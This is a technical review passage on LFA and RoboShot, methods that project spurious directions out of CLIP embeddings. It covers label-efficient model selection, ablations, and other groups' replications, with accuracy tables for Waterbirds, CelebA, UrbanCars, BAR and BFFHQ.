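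### How much 100 images can measure

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the number of images in each group. These counts determine the expected contents of a random sample of 100. The last column shows the expected contents for a sample drawn from data distributed like the training set.

| Dataset | Group | Images in validation set | Expected in 100 validation images | Expected in 100 training images |
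|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 467 | 38.9 | 73.0 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 466 | 38.9 | 3.8 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 133 | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 133 | 11.1 | 22.0 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 8,535 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 8,276 | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 2,874 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 182 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

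If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p, its measured accuracy on n images from that group has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

LFA classifies about 54% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly. With 11 images from that group, the standard error is 15 percentage points, so a matrix with 54% accuracy could easily score 40% or 70%. The full validation set has 133 images of each waterbird group, which reduces the standard error to 4.3 points. A standard error of 5 points would require labelling about 900 randomly sampled images.

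The problem is worse on CelebA, where a random sample of 100 images has a 40% chance of containing no blond men and a 37% chance of containing exactly one. If there is only one, any matrix that misclassifies him has a worst-group accuracy of zero on that sample. Waterbirds would have the same problem if the sample resembled the training data, because it would contain no waterbird on land 31% of the time.

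These errors overstate the difficulty of choosing between two matrices, because both classify the same images and only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. Even so, a hundred labels can detect a matrix that performs very badly but can't rank similar ones. Suppose that two candidates disagree on 4% of images and that one is truly better by 1 point. On 100 images, the measured difference in average accuracy has a standard error of 2 points, twice the true difference. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference would take about 1,600 labels. In a group with 11 sampled images, the two candidates have a 64% chance of agreeing on all of them.

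Yet LFA's scores with 100 labels are close to its scores with the full validation set, and on CelebA its worst-group score varied by only 1.2 points between seeds. The score for Seo and Han's class-specific scaling, tuned on about 200 CelebA images, varied by 10.3 points. Most likely, the published learning rates barely change the matrix, so the candidates are all similar and a poor choice lowers the score only slightly. If so, the result doesn't show that 100 labels are enough to select a model in general. Higher learning rates would allow LFA to improve more on RoboShot, but would also make the choice of model matter more.

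### Selecting without group annotations

Researchers have studied whether class labels alone can select a robust model mostly with networks trained on labelled data. In the largest comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tested 14 criteria for deciding when to stop training without group annotations, and measured how far worst-group accuracy fell below its value at the best stopping point. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points for four of the criteria.

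| Criterion on the validation set | All 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 | 7.2 | 18.6 |
| Lowest calibration error | 17.9 | 11.0 | 20.5 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class the model classifies least accurately, and balanced accuracy is the mean of the per-class accuracies. Both need the same labels as overall accuracy. On CelebA, where 85% of people are not blond, a model that misses many blond people can still have high overall accuracy, but it will score lower on these two criteria.

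The comparison is with an oracle that selects the model using test results, so even a user with group annotations would do somewhat worse. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues found that selecting by worst-class accuracy, without group annotations, lowered performance by less than 2 points on average.

Worst-class accuracy suits LFA particularly well if LFA's training mostly moves the threshold between classes, because a shift that improves one class at the other's expense lowers the score. It is also less affected by small samples than worst-group accuracy. A random 100 validation images contain about 22 waterbirds or 15 blond people, depending on the dataset, but only about 11 images or one, respectively, from the smallest group. The standard error is still around 10 points, though. The 2.4-point shortfall comes from full validation sets of 349 to more than 80,000 images, so we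 shouldn't expect it to hold with 100.

A class average can also hide poor accuracy on a small group. Blond men are 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set. If a classifier recognised 90% of blond women and 40% of blond men, its accuracy on the blond class would still be 87%. This may partly explain why the shortfall is larger on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) explains why overall accuracy works so badly for choosing a model. When the validation set contains the same misleading correlation as the training set, a model that relies on the correlation scores higher than one that ignores it, so selection tends to reject the better model. The paper proposes a "Price of Unawareness" to measure how much worst-group accuracy can be lost, in the worst case, by selecting without group labels. A value above 1 means there is a loss.

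#### Guessing the groups

Some methods guess the groups. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) train a deliberately simple classifier that tends to rely on the misleading cue. They then group the validation images by true class and by that classifier's prediction. For example, a landbird that it classifies as a waterbird is probably on water. The selection score is the average of the accuracies on these inferred groups, or the lowest of them when there are few classes.

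Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without any group annotations. Among the methods in their table that used group annotations for validation but not for training, the best reached 90.5% and 88.1%. The same table lists ordinary training at 47.2% on CelebA without group annotations for validation and 77.8% with them, but the rows come from different papers, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the annotations help.

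Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the validation score more directly by comparing it with group-balanced test accuracy across many hyperparameter settings, on a version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset with artificial corruptions as the cue. The correlation was 0.82 when the simple classifier was a linear layer on features learned without labels, and 0.69 when it was a network trained end to end. They attribute the lower correlation to the network's ability to fit its training set completely. Such a network also makes few mistakes on the validation set, and the minority groups are inferred from those mistakes. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) avoids the problem by clustering the training images by their visual features and using the clusters as groups for validation.

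More simply, an LFA user could divide the validation images into groups using the phrases that the language model has already supplied for the misleading cue. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues do something similar in a 2026 method that needs a small reference set with equal numbers from each group. When group annotations are unavailable, they assign each image to the attribute whose text embedding has the largest inner product with the image's embedding, using text such as "a photo of a land background" or "a photo of a water background". Applying this rule to LFA's validation images would require no group labels. It would work only for cues that the language model had named, so the validation score would not reflect a cue missing from the directions.

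#### Avoiding the choice

Some studies find that little selection is necessary if the method can fail in only a few ways. LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on the labelled training images, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on half of the validation set with the classes balanced. They fixed every setting in advance and used no group annotations, even for selection. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.6%, against 92.4% for the same procedure with balanced groups. The similar results are unsurprising, given the balanced backgrounds. On CelebA, which is the more realistic case, accuracy was 73.7% against 87.0%, so the lack of group annotations lowered it by 13 points.

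Their other method, SELF, adjusts the last layer using the held-out images on which the final network disagrees most with an earlier version of itself. They normally compared its 27 combinations of settings using group annotations on the other half of the validation set. When they cut those annotations to 1%, leaving six images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA, they report that SELF still worked well. Six images are too few to rank 27 combinations, so most of them must have been about equally good. The same is probably true for LFA, whose settings are chosen with 100 labels.

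Few-shot adapters for CLIP, which learn from a handful of labelled images per class, provide evidence closer to LFA. *BayesAdapter* (Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis et al., 2024) compared eight of them without a validation set, on 11 datasets with one to 32 images per class. With a vision transformer as the image encoder, a standard linear probe averaged 62.8% accuracy, and a probe called CLAP averaged 77.0%. CLAP's training starts from the class text embeddings and penalizes moving away from them, which keeps it close to zero-shot classification even without a validation set. *BayesAdapter* also cites CLAP's original paper for the finding that earlier adapters get much worse without validation data. These averages don't measure accuracy on the worst group.

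LFA already has the good starting point but lacks the penalty. Adding (λ/2)‖Π − Π₀‖² to its average loss would give the loss a minimum, at

Π = Π₀ + (1/λ)(ū − v̄)μᵀ

This is the matrix that ordinary LFA training reaches at τ = 1/λ. The penalty therefore gives the same candidates as stopping at different times, and choosing λ is the same problem as choosing when to stop. The penalty would save labels only if one value of λ worked across many tasks, which nobody has tested.

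### Spending the labels well

By these calculations, choosing which images to label is better than drawing them at random. With 25 images from each of the four Waterbirds groups, the standard error for the worst group falls from 15 points to 10. On CelebA, the same split includes 25 blond men, where a random sample of 100 would include about one. Finding 25 by random search would mean looking through about 2,700 photographs, so the user would instead have CLIP predict each image's class and attribute, then label 25 images from each predicted group. However, blond men whom CLIP misclassifies as dark-haired would rarely enter the sample, and those are the errors that matter. Weighting each labelled image by the number of unlabelled images it represents corrects this bias on average but adds noise. If even this is too much work, 50 images from each class are a reasonable sample for estimating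 worst-class accuracy.

LFA trains without labels, so no labelled images have to be set aside for training, and all 100 can be used to score every candidate. Cross-validation is still useful for estimating the accuracy of the selected model. The user picks τ on 80 images, measures accuracy on the other 20, and repeats this until each image has been in the test set once. If the five rounds pick very different values of τ, the labels provide little basis for choosing between them. When there are very few group labels, *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) uses the same labels to retrain the last layer and to select the model, without splitting them, and relies on strong regularisation to prevent overfitting.

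With so few labels, it is probably best to fix the stopping point in advance. The user would choose one value of τ before looking at any labels, then compare the resulting matrix with Π₀. This replaces thousands of comparisons with one, which can be made with a sign test. If the two matrices disagree on six of the 100 images and the trained one is right on all six, the chance of a split this lopsided between equally good matrices is about 3%. With five out of five, it is 6%. If the evidence is weaker, keeping Π₀ is the sensible default. The check is necessary because LFA's training may push towards the wrong class, depending on the order in which the phrases were subtracted.

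Researchers should report the selection metric, the labels it required, how often they checked the validation set and how they broke ties. In Yang and colleagues' data, switching the selection metric from overall to worst-class accuracy changed the average shortfall on CelebA by 13.6 points without any change to the training. LFA's gain over RoboShot on the same dataset is about 3 points, so selecting models differently for two methods could easily reverse their ranking.

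## Ablations: which directions help and which do harm

Nobody appears to have published ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) of LFA itself, but Adila and colleagues ran several on RoboShot. A direction that harms RoboShot will usually harm LFA too, because LFA's final matrix stays close to RoboShot's and its loss uses the same spurious and useful directions.

### Removing and amplifying separately

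One experiment compared removing spurious directions, amplifying useful ones, and doing both. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP adapted to medical images.

| Dataset and model | Zero-shot | Removal only | Amplification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 54.4 |
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
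| PACS, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 86.3 |
| VLCS, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 20.5 | 22.7 | 29.5 | 33.0 |
| Chest X-rays (CXR14), BiomedCLIP | 28.9 | 41.8 | 21.8 | 41.6 |

Removal produces most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA, where there is one misleading cue to name, while amplification matters more on PACS and VLCS. Results for the other three models (CLIP ViT-L/14, ALIGN and AltCLIP) are broadly similar. Averaged over all four models, removal alone raised worst-group accuracy by 11.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.5 on CelebA, but by less than one point on PACS and VLCS. Amplification alone added 4.9 points on VLCS and 0.2 on CelebA. The VLCS figures are based on very few images, so the size of the effects there is uncertain.

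The effects of removal and amplification are not additive. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, removal alone gained 8.5 points and amplification alone gained 2.5, but together they gained 17.9. With AltCLIP on the same dataset, removal alone reached 59.0%, and adding amplification lowered that to 54.8%.

Across all 17 combinations of model and dataset, combining removal and amplification was best in nine, removal alone in five and amplification alone in two. The unedited model was best in the remaining one, AltCLIP on CelebA. Adila and colleagues write that whenever the full method fails to beat the baseline, removal or amplification alone still does. This is true for two of the three failures, ALIGN on Waterbirds and ALIGN on PACS, but not for AltCLIP on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 79.7% before any edit, 75.6% with removal, 79.0% with amplification and 77.2% with both.

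Someone with no labels can't tell which version to use. An LFA user with 100 labels could compare all three as starting points. This may be a better use of the labels than choosing between learning rates, because the versions' scores often differ by several points. *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on steering language models, chooses between removing and boosting according to the task. It also selects directions separately for each input, and subtracts a harmful direction only when the embedding points along it. This subtraction rule would not suit Waterbirds, where land misleads the classifier as much as water does.

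### What removal costs

An image's margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. Adila and colleagues found on both Waterbirds and CelebA that removing the spurious directions raised the margin for images that break the spurious correlation and lowered it for images that follow it.

Average accuracy can therefore rise or fall. On Waterbirds, removal alone raised it from 80.7% to 82.0% for ViT-B/32 but lowered it from 88.7% to 82.7% for ViT-L/14 and from 90.1% to 81.4% for AltCLIP. The test set's balanced backgrounds also favour removal. In data like the training set, where 95% of images follow the correlation, the losses on those images would dominate the average.

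Imprecise text directions only partly explain the trade-off. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, erased the backgrounds from the Waterbirds photographs themselves. With all three image encoders they tried, CLIP then did better on both minority groups and worse on waterbirds on water. Accuracy on landbirds on land changed relatively little. CLIP evidently uses water to recognise waterbirds, so any method that removes the water must lose some correct answers.

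Amplification should raise margins in every group, and on CelebA it raised them considerably. But larger margins on images the classifier already gets right don't correct any errors, and accuracy did not improve. For ViT-B/32, adding amplification to removal lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 80.5% and average accuracy from 85.2% to 84.8%.

### One good direction among several weak ones

The RoboShot paper also tests removing single directions from Waterbirds embeddings, presumably those of ViT-B/32. Zero-shot classification with ViT-B/32 scores 80.7% on average and 27.9% on the worst group.

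| Pair of phrases, each beginning "a bird" | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| with coastal migration / with inland migration | 76.0 | 26.0 |
| with keratin feathers / with hydrophobic feathers | 80.8 | 29.3 |
| that eats bugs / that eats mainly fish | 79.6 | 30.2 |
| that lives in watery environments / that lives on land | 86.2 | 52.2 |

The habitat pair alone did slightly better than the whole list of spurious directions, which reached 50.4% on the worst group and 82.0% on average. The migration pair describes something no photograph shows, but removing it still lowered average accuracy by almost five points.

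This seems to conflict with another result from Adila and colleagues, who found that accuracy rises almost linearly with the number of directions. Both results can be true, for example if only one of n directions matters. A random selection of m directions includes it with probability m/n, so accuracy averaged over many selections would rise linearly with m even though the other directions contribute nothing. Scoring each direction separately would show whether this happened.

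The words used to define a direction matter as well as its subject. In a test with the bare class names "landbird" and "waterbird", removing the directions for the single words "land" and "water" raised worst-group accuracy only from 29.6% to 31.5%. When Adila and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with the average embedding of many related concepts, worst-group accuracy rose to 55.1%, but average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8%.

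Averaging also helped a different method, TIE*, which guesses each image's background and shifts the embedding a fixed amount away from it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) averaged five descriptions of each background, such as ocean, lake and river for water. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 61.2% to 65.0% with ViT-B/32 and from 34.1% to 38.6% with ResNet-50, but did not improve with ViT-L/14.

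Dai and Joshi compared text with photographs as a source of directions. For each Waterbirds image, they projected out one embedding that matched its background and then classified the image zero-shot. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% without the projection. It fell to 17.5% with a general text about land or a body of water, but rose to 46.6% with a more specific text, such as "a photo of a lake" or "a photo of a forest", and to 57.9% with a random photograph of the same kind of place. This method requires knowing each image's background, so it is not label-free, but the results indicate how good a direction could be. RoboShot's projections instead use the difference between two phrases.

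Dai and Joshi also ran a control that RoboShot's ablations lack, in which they projected out a meaningless string of letters and digits. On CelebA, a linear probe trained with class labels scored 47.2% on the worst group. Projecting out a text that named the person's gender raised this to 68.3%, and projecting out the meaningless string raised it to 61.7%, about two thirds of the same gain. This is probably because CLIP's text embeddings share a large component, so removing any of them shifts the scores of all images in a similar way. RoboShot cancels most of that component when it subtracts one phrase from another, so its gains may be more specific to the cue. Removing the difference between two unrelated phrases would be an easy way to check.

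### Why ALIGN fails on Waterbirds

RoboShot's worst failure came with ALIGN, using the same list of differences from ChatGPT that worked for CLIP.

| ALIGN on Waterbirds | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 72.0 | 50.3 |
| Removal only | 56.4 | 41.6 |
| Amplification only | 62.8 | 56.4 |
| Both | 50.9 | 41.0 |

Adila and colleagues trace the failure to ALIGN's text encoder, which barely separates the spurious directions from the useful ones, so removing the spurious directions also removes the useful ones.

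The class vectors come from the same text encoder and may also contribute to the problem. Rejecting v from an image is equivalent to rejecting it from the class vectors, so if v is parallel to the class difference c¹ − c⁰, that difference becomes zero and every image gets the same score for both classes.

A model that Lu and colleagues use to analyse RoboShot makes this easy to see. Each image has a background coordinate a and a bird coordinate y. The spurious direction is (1, α), where α is the amount of bird mixed into it, and the class difference is (1, β). Working through the rejection gives a score gap of

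(β − α)(y − αa) / (1 + α²)

With a perfect direction, α = 0 and only the bird affects the prediction. As α grows, the background re-enters the second factor with the opposite sign, so the groups that were easy become hard. If a and y are each ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, worst-group accuracy falls from 84% at α = 0 to 67% at α = 0.5, as long as β > α. At α = β the gap is zero for every image, and when α exceeds β the classifier reverses every answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that RoboShot needs a nearly exact spurious direction, and that their own method tolerates errors better.

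ALIGN's average of 56.4% after removal is what one would expect if α is close to β. The image embeddings support this explanation. RoboShot's developers measured the distance between the two classes relative to the spread within each class, and for ALIGN this ratio barely changed, from 1.072 before the edit to 1.076 after it. The two kinds of bird were apparently no harder to tell apart in the edited embeddings, but the class vectors no longer distinguished them.

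Amplification alone gave the best worst-group accuracy, 56.4%, and Adila and colleagues describe it as the best version for this case. But it also lowered average accuracy by 9.2 points, or about 530 more errors on the 5,794 test images, so most users would probably prefer to leave ALIGN unedited.

RoboShot raised ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 77.2% to 83.4%, so the failure comes from this combination of encoder and phrases rather than from ALIGN in general. A user could check for the problem beforehand, without labels, by computing the cosine similarity of v with u and with c¹ − c⁰. If either value is near 1 or −1, that is a reason not to remove v.

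LFA's training would probably not repair the damage. When the average spurious and useful directions coincide, the two terms of the loss cancel for every matrix, so the gradient is zero and Π keeps the value RoboShot gave it.

### Leaving out the QR step

Adila and colleagues also tested removal and amplification together without the QR decomposition that makes the directions perpendicular. The scores below are for ViT-B/32.

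| Dataset | Average, with QR | Average, without | Worst group, with QR | Worst group, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.0 | 79.6 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
| CelebA | 84.8 | 86.5 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| PACS | 97.0 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 33.0 |
| VLCS | 76.5 | 30.7 | 33.0 | 0.0 |

Amplifying overlapping directions causes the collapse on PACS and VLCS. On PACS, removal alone works almost as well without QR, scoring 82.9% compared with 83.7% with it.

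On two-class tasks, leaving out QR raised worst-group accuracy in five of nine combinations and lowered it in four. Adila and colleagues had expected QR to help there too. QR may remove too much because it stretches the small remainder of a near-duplicate direction to full length. Without QR, most of that remainder stays in the embedding. This explanation is more likely than the one they suggest, that the language model's directions are already almost perpendicular. If they were, QR would change very little, but on Waterbirds it changed worst-group accuracy by eight points.

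Omitting QR from RoboShot, a one-line change, can improve worst-group accuracy as much as training LFA does. On CelebA, RoboShot without QR scores 86.5% on average and 83.5% on the worst group, compared with 86.7% and 83.4% for LFA with the full validation set. On Waterbirds, it beats LFA on the worst group, 62.5% to 55.2%, but has a lower average, 79.6% to 83.8%. Omitting QR isn't a safe default, though, because it lowered ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 41.0% to 36.5%, and choosing case by case requires labels.

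### Weaker language models

The directions in these experiments came from ChatGPT. Adila and colleagues also tried three other language models, again with ViT-B/32. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | ChatGPT | Flan-T5 | GPT-2 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9 | 54.4 | 32.4 | 39.9 | 36.5 |
| CelebA | 72.7 | 80.5 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| PACS | 82.1 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 74.0 | 71.9 |
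| VLCS | 20.5 | 33.0 | 20.5 | 26.1 | 18.2 |

The RoboShot paper concludes that the method still beats zero-shot classification when it uses weaker models. The table supports this only in part. Of the 12 results with the three weaker models, six are above zero-shot, one is equal and five are below. All three did worse than zero-shot on PACS.

The language models were given different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model quality. ChatGPT was asked for the differences between the classes, LLaMA was asked for the characteristics of each class, and Flan-T5 and GPT-2 were given only sentence openings to complete. This may be why GPT-2, the oldest of the four, beat LLaMA on three of the four datasets.

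All four models are far behind those available in 2026, which would probably write better lists. But a better list would not have helped with ALIGN if its text encoder mapped different phrases to the same direction. Naming the cue correctly is also not always enough. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, Mertia and colleagues found that two similar methods given accurate descriptions still did worse than a linear classifier on unedited embeddings.

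### ImageNet and text classification

On ImageNet, RoboShot changed ViT-B/32's accuracy by about 1.1%. Its developers expected a small change because CLIP already handles ImageNet well and no single cue accounts for its errors there. The result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the edit does little damage when there is no specific problem to fix. The number of directions must have been limited, though, because a thousand classes make 499,500 pairs, and removing 512 independent directions would erase the embedding completely.

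For text, RoboShot only removes directions. Adila and colleagues tested it on embeddings from a BERT model and OpenAI's Ada. Worst-group accuracy rose by 1.7 to 14.0 points on the two toxic-comment datasets, CivilComments and HateXplain, where the directions come from annotations. It rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points on Amazon reviews and a gender classification task, where the directions come from ChatGPT. The annotations may have supplied better directions, but the toxic-comment tasks also started from much lower scores and had more room to improve. The smallest group in HateXplain has only six comments. On CivilComments, BERT's average accuracy after the edit was 49.7%, which is too low to be useful for detecting toxic comments.

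The RoboShot paper also tests a calibration method that corrects for a model's preference for one label over another. On the gender task with Ada embeddings, calibration raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 77.8%, while RoboShot reached 60.1% alone and 77.9% when combined with calibration. On CivilComments with Ada, calibration lowered worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 31.2%, while RoboShot raised it to 44.9%. The right correction therefore depends heavily on whether errors come from a misleading cue or from a preference for one label, and a language model's list of differences can address only the cue.

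## Tests by other research groups

RoboShot's developers ran the ablations, chose the datasets and wrote the prompts. At least four other groups have since run the closed formula, each as a baseline for its own method. None of them trained the matrix Π, so their results test only the starting point of LFA.

### A common test on frozen embeddings

Mertia and colleagues ran the most informative of these tests, giving the same frozen CLIP embeddings to RoboShot and four other methods. Like RoboShot, *PRISM* (2025) uses a language model to identify cues, but it learns a projection from written scene descriptions. PRISM-mini projects out the cue directions with a formula instead of learning a projection, so it is the most similar of the four to RoboShot. FairerCLIP learns new image and text representations after the user names the cue. SEM changes only the text embeddings and doesn't need a named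 cue.

Mertia and colleagues tuned the settings of every method and averaged the results over three random seeds. They used CLIP ViT-L/14, with a higher-resolution version for Waterbirds, so they did not repeat the ViT-B/32 experiments on LFA. They were also promoting a competing method, a matrix trained on pairs of similar images.

They classified each set of embeddings with both the prompt rule (ordinary zero-shot classification) and a linear head (a linear probe, here a logistic regression). The prompt-rule results matter more for LFA because it uses that rule.

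The test with a linear head instead measures whether the edit helps a classifier that learns from biased data. RoboShot is a linear map apart from rescaling, so any classifier the head can learn after the edit, it could also learn before. The edit can therefore help only by making the head less likely to learn the shortcut, and it does harm if it removes directions the head needs.

### UrbanCars: two shortcuts at once

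The "worst joint" columns below give percent accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group in which both the background and the second object conflict with the class.

| Embeddings | Prompt rule, all images | Prompt rule, worst joint | Linear head, all images | Linear head, worst joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.00 | 0.00 | 81.18 | 38.71 |
| RoboShot | 51.81 | 0.00 | 72.40 | 8.06 |
| PRISM | 53.43 | 1.61 | 61.49 | 3.23 |
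| PRISM-mini | 53.63 | 6.45 | 73.79 | 11.29 |
| FairerCLIP | 81.25 | 58.06 | 50.81 | 8.06 |
| SEM | 78.63 | 61.29 | as unedited | as unedited |

(The supplement puts the unedited head's overall accuracy at 83.87%, which also fits the gap stated in the main text. The worst-group figure is the same in both places.)

With a linear head, RoboShot greatly lowers accuracy. The percentages fit a group of 62 images, of which the unedited head classifies 24 correctly, RoboShot 5 and PRISM 2. RoboShot's loss of 19 images is well outside sampling error, but the three-image difference between RoboShot and PRISM could easily be chance.

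Under the prompt rule, RoboShot scores 0% on the worst joint group, the same as unedited CLIP. The shortcuts are only part of the problem, because the prompts must also favour one class. Unedited CLIP scored 4.03% on the worst group with a conflicting background and 13.71% on the worst group with a conflicting object. If its errors had fallen evenly on the two classes, an overall accuracy of 50% would require those two scores to add up to at least 50%, but they add up to less than 18%. RoboShot's scores show the same imbalance, which its formula isn't designed to correct. LFA's training mostly moves the threshold between classes, so it might have helped here if the threshold happened to move in the right direction.

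SEM's result is encouraging for the general idea of a linear map. SEM reaches 61.29% by changing only the class vectors, so the original image embeddings contain the information needed and a linear classifier can use it. The same change can be rewritten as an edit to the image embeddings, which means some matrix Π must do equally well, but RoboShot's directions don't lead to that matrix.

### Naming the true shortcuts

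These methods may have failed because the language model proposed the wrong cues. Mertia and colleagues ran an oracle test of this explanation on PRISM and PRISM-mini, but not on RoboShot. They replaced the language model's proposals with an expert's accurate description of both shortcuts and left the rest of each method unchanged. PRISM received sentences covering all eight combinations of class, background and object, such as a country car on a city street next to a fire hydrant. PRISM-mini received only each cue's possible values.

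| Method | Prompt rule, language model | Prompt rule, oracle | Linear head, language model | Linear head, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1.61 | 30.65 | 3.23 | 17.74 |
| PRISM-mini | 6.45 | 9.68 | 11.29 | 20.97 |

The scores are again for the worst joint group. All of them improve, so bad guesses were part of the problem, but none reaches the 38.71% that a linear head scores on unedited embeddings. Mertia and colleagues conclude that correct cues are necessary but not sufficient.

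That conclusion depends on having class labels for the training images, since the 38.71% baseline uses them. Without labels, the baseline is unedited CLIP's 0.00%, and the oracle makes PRISM far better by comparison, raising it from one correct image to 19 out of 62. However, PRISM-mini is the better guide to RoboShot, and it improved only from four correct images to six under the prompt rule.

Mertia and colleagues suggest that correct cues did not help more because the two shortcuts overlap. Their text directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58 even without the component that both share with the class. Removing one direction leaves √(1 − 0.58²), or about 81%, of the length of the other, so a classifier that can no longer use the background can rely on the object instead. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which introduced UrbanCars, named this problem after the arcade game.

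Overlap is a good explanation when the language model returns only one cue. That probably happened here, because the link between a city car and a city street is common knowledge, while the second object is an artifact of how the images were made. Overlap explains the oracle results less well, because a method given both directions can project out both completely, as RoboShot does with its QR step.

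Two other causes seem more likely. The text directions may only roughly match the way images encode the cues, so removing them would leave some cue information that a classifier can use. The edit may also remove some information about the class. The UrbanCars classes are "urban car" and "country car", and both cues also contrast urban with country, so it's hard to describe a cue without also describing the class.

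The background shortcut also affects the embeddings about as much as the class does. In the unedited embeddings, two images with the same class and background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing the background lowers it to 0.589, and changing the class instead lowers it to 0.584. An edit that removes slightly too much or too little could therefore change many predictions.

### Collapses on BAR and BFFHQ

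RoboShot did even worse on BAR and BFFHQ, two datasets that each have only one main shortcut. A model can use the place to guess the action in BAR, and gender to guess age in BFFHQ. The table uses the version of each dataset with the fewest training images that break the correlation (1% for BAR and 0.5% for BFFHQ).

| Dataset | Rule | Average, unedited | Average, RoboShot | Worst group, unedited | Worst group, RoboShot |
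|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | prompts | 96.49 | 24.08 | 74.65 | 0.00 |
| BAR | linear head | 96.13 | 92.10 | 70.42 | 54.90 |
| BFFHQ | prompts | 70.70 | 47.90 | 37.60 | 2.80 |
| BFFHQ | linear head | 90.80 | 79.10 | 78.00 | 56.00 |
| Waterbirds | prompts | 86.20 | 72.10 | 39.60 | 41.90 |
| Waterbirds | linear head | 88.47 | 83.50 | 73.67 | 63.60 |

On BAR, average accuracy under the prompt rule falls from 96% to 24%, not far above the 17% expected from random guessing among six actions. A linear head on the same edited embeddings still gets 92% right. Evidently the actions remained distinguishable after the edit, but the image embeddings no longer matched the class prompts, much as happened with ALIGN on Waterbirds.

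The BAR result also resembles the collapse on VLCS when Adila and colleagues left out the QR step, so it would be worth checking whether that step was active in this test. A missing QR step can't be the whole explanation, because BFFHQ has only two classes and RoboShot still scored below chance there.

A weak language model is not a good explanation either, because PRISM also relies on a language model and raised worst-group accuracy on BFFHQ from 37.6% to 87.6% under the prompt rule. PRISM uses different questions to prompt its model, which may have produced a better list of cues, but a language model was clearly able to supply useful ones.

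With a linear head, the damage shrinks as more training images break the correlation. On BFFHQ, RoboShot trails the unedited embeddings by 22.0 points when 0.5% of the training images break it, and by 15.2, 8.8 and 3.6 points at 1%, 2% and 5%. With more of these images, the head learns from the labels to ignore the shortcut and can partly make up for a bad edit.

On Waterbirds, which the developers also used, RoboShot raises accuracy on the worst group under the prompt rule by 2.3 points, or about 15 of 642 images, but it makes roughly 820 more errors on the whole test set of 5,794 images.

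An LFA user who started from the same matrices would inherit these failures, and the training steps in the published settings are too small to repair a classifier that gets 24% of BAR right. The user could detect the problem with the labelled validation set, though. On 100 labelled BAR images, unedited CLIP would get about 96 right and RoboShot about 24. Even the 14-point drop on Waterbirds would usually be visible. The published procedure compares trained matrices only with each other, so the user would need to add unedited CLIP to the candidates. This takes almost no effort and is probably the most valuable use of the labels.

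### RoboShot on Waterbirds in other papers

Other groups report weaker results for RoboShot than its developers did. Lu and colleagues used it as one of the baselines for their own method, TIE. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran it on five models in *SAGE*, which tests a way of choosing prompt templates. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) used it with phrase pairs fixed in advance, so their test leaves out the language model. The table compares these groups' Waterbirds scores under the prompt rule with the developers' scores.

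| Test | Model | Average, zero-shot | Average, RoboShot | Worst group, zero-shot | Worst group, RoboShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adila and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 27.9 | 54.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 68.5 | 71.9 | 41.4 | 54.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 27.5 | 39.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
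| Ye and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.6 | 79.8 | 27.6 | 48.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 69.1 | 35.4 | 26.6 |
| Ye and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 41.0 | 27.6 |
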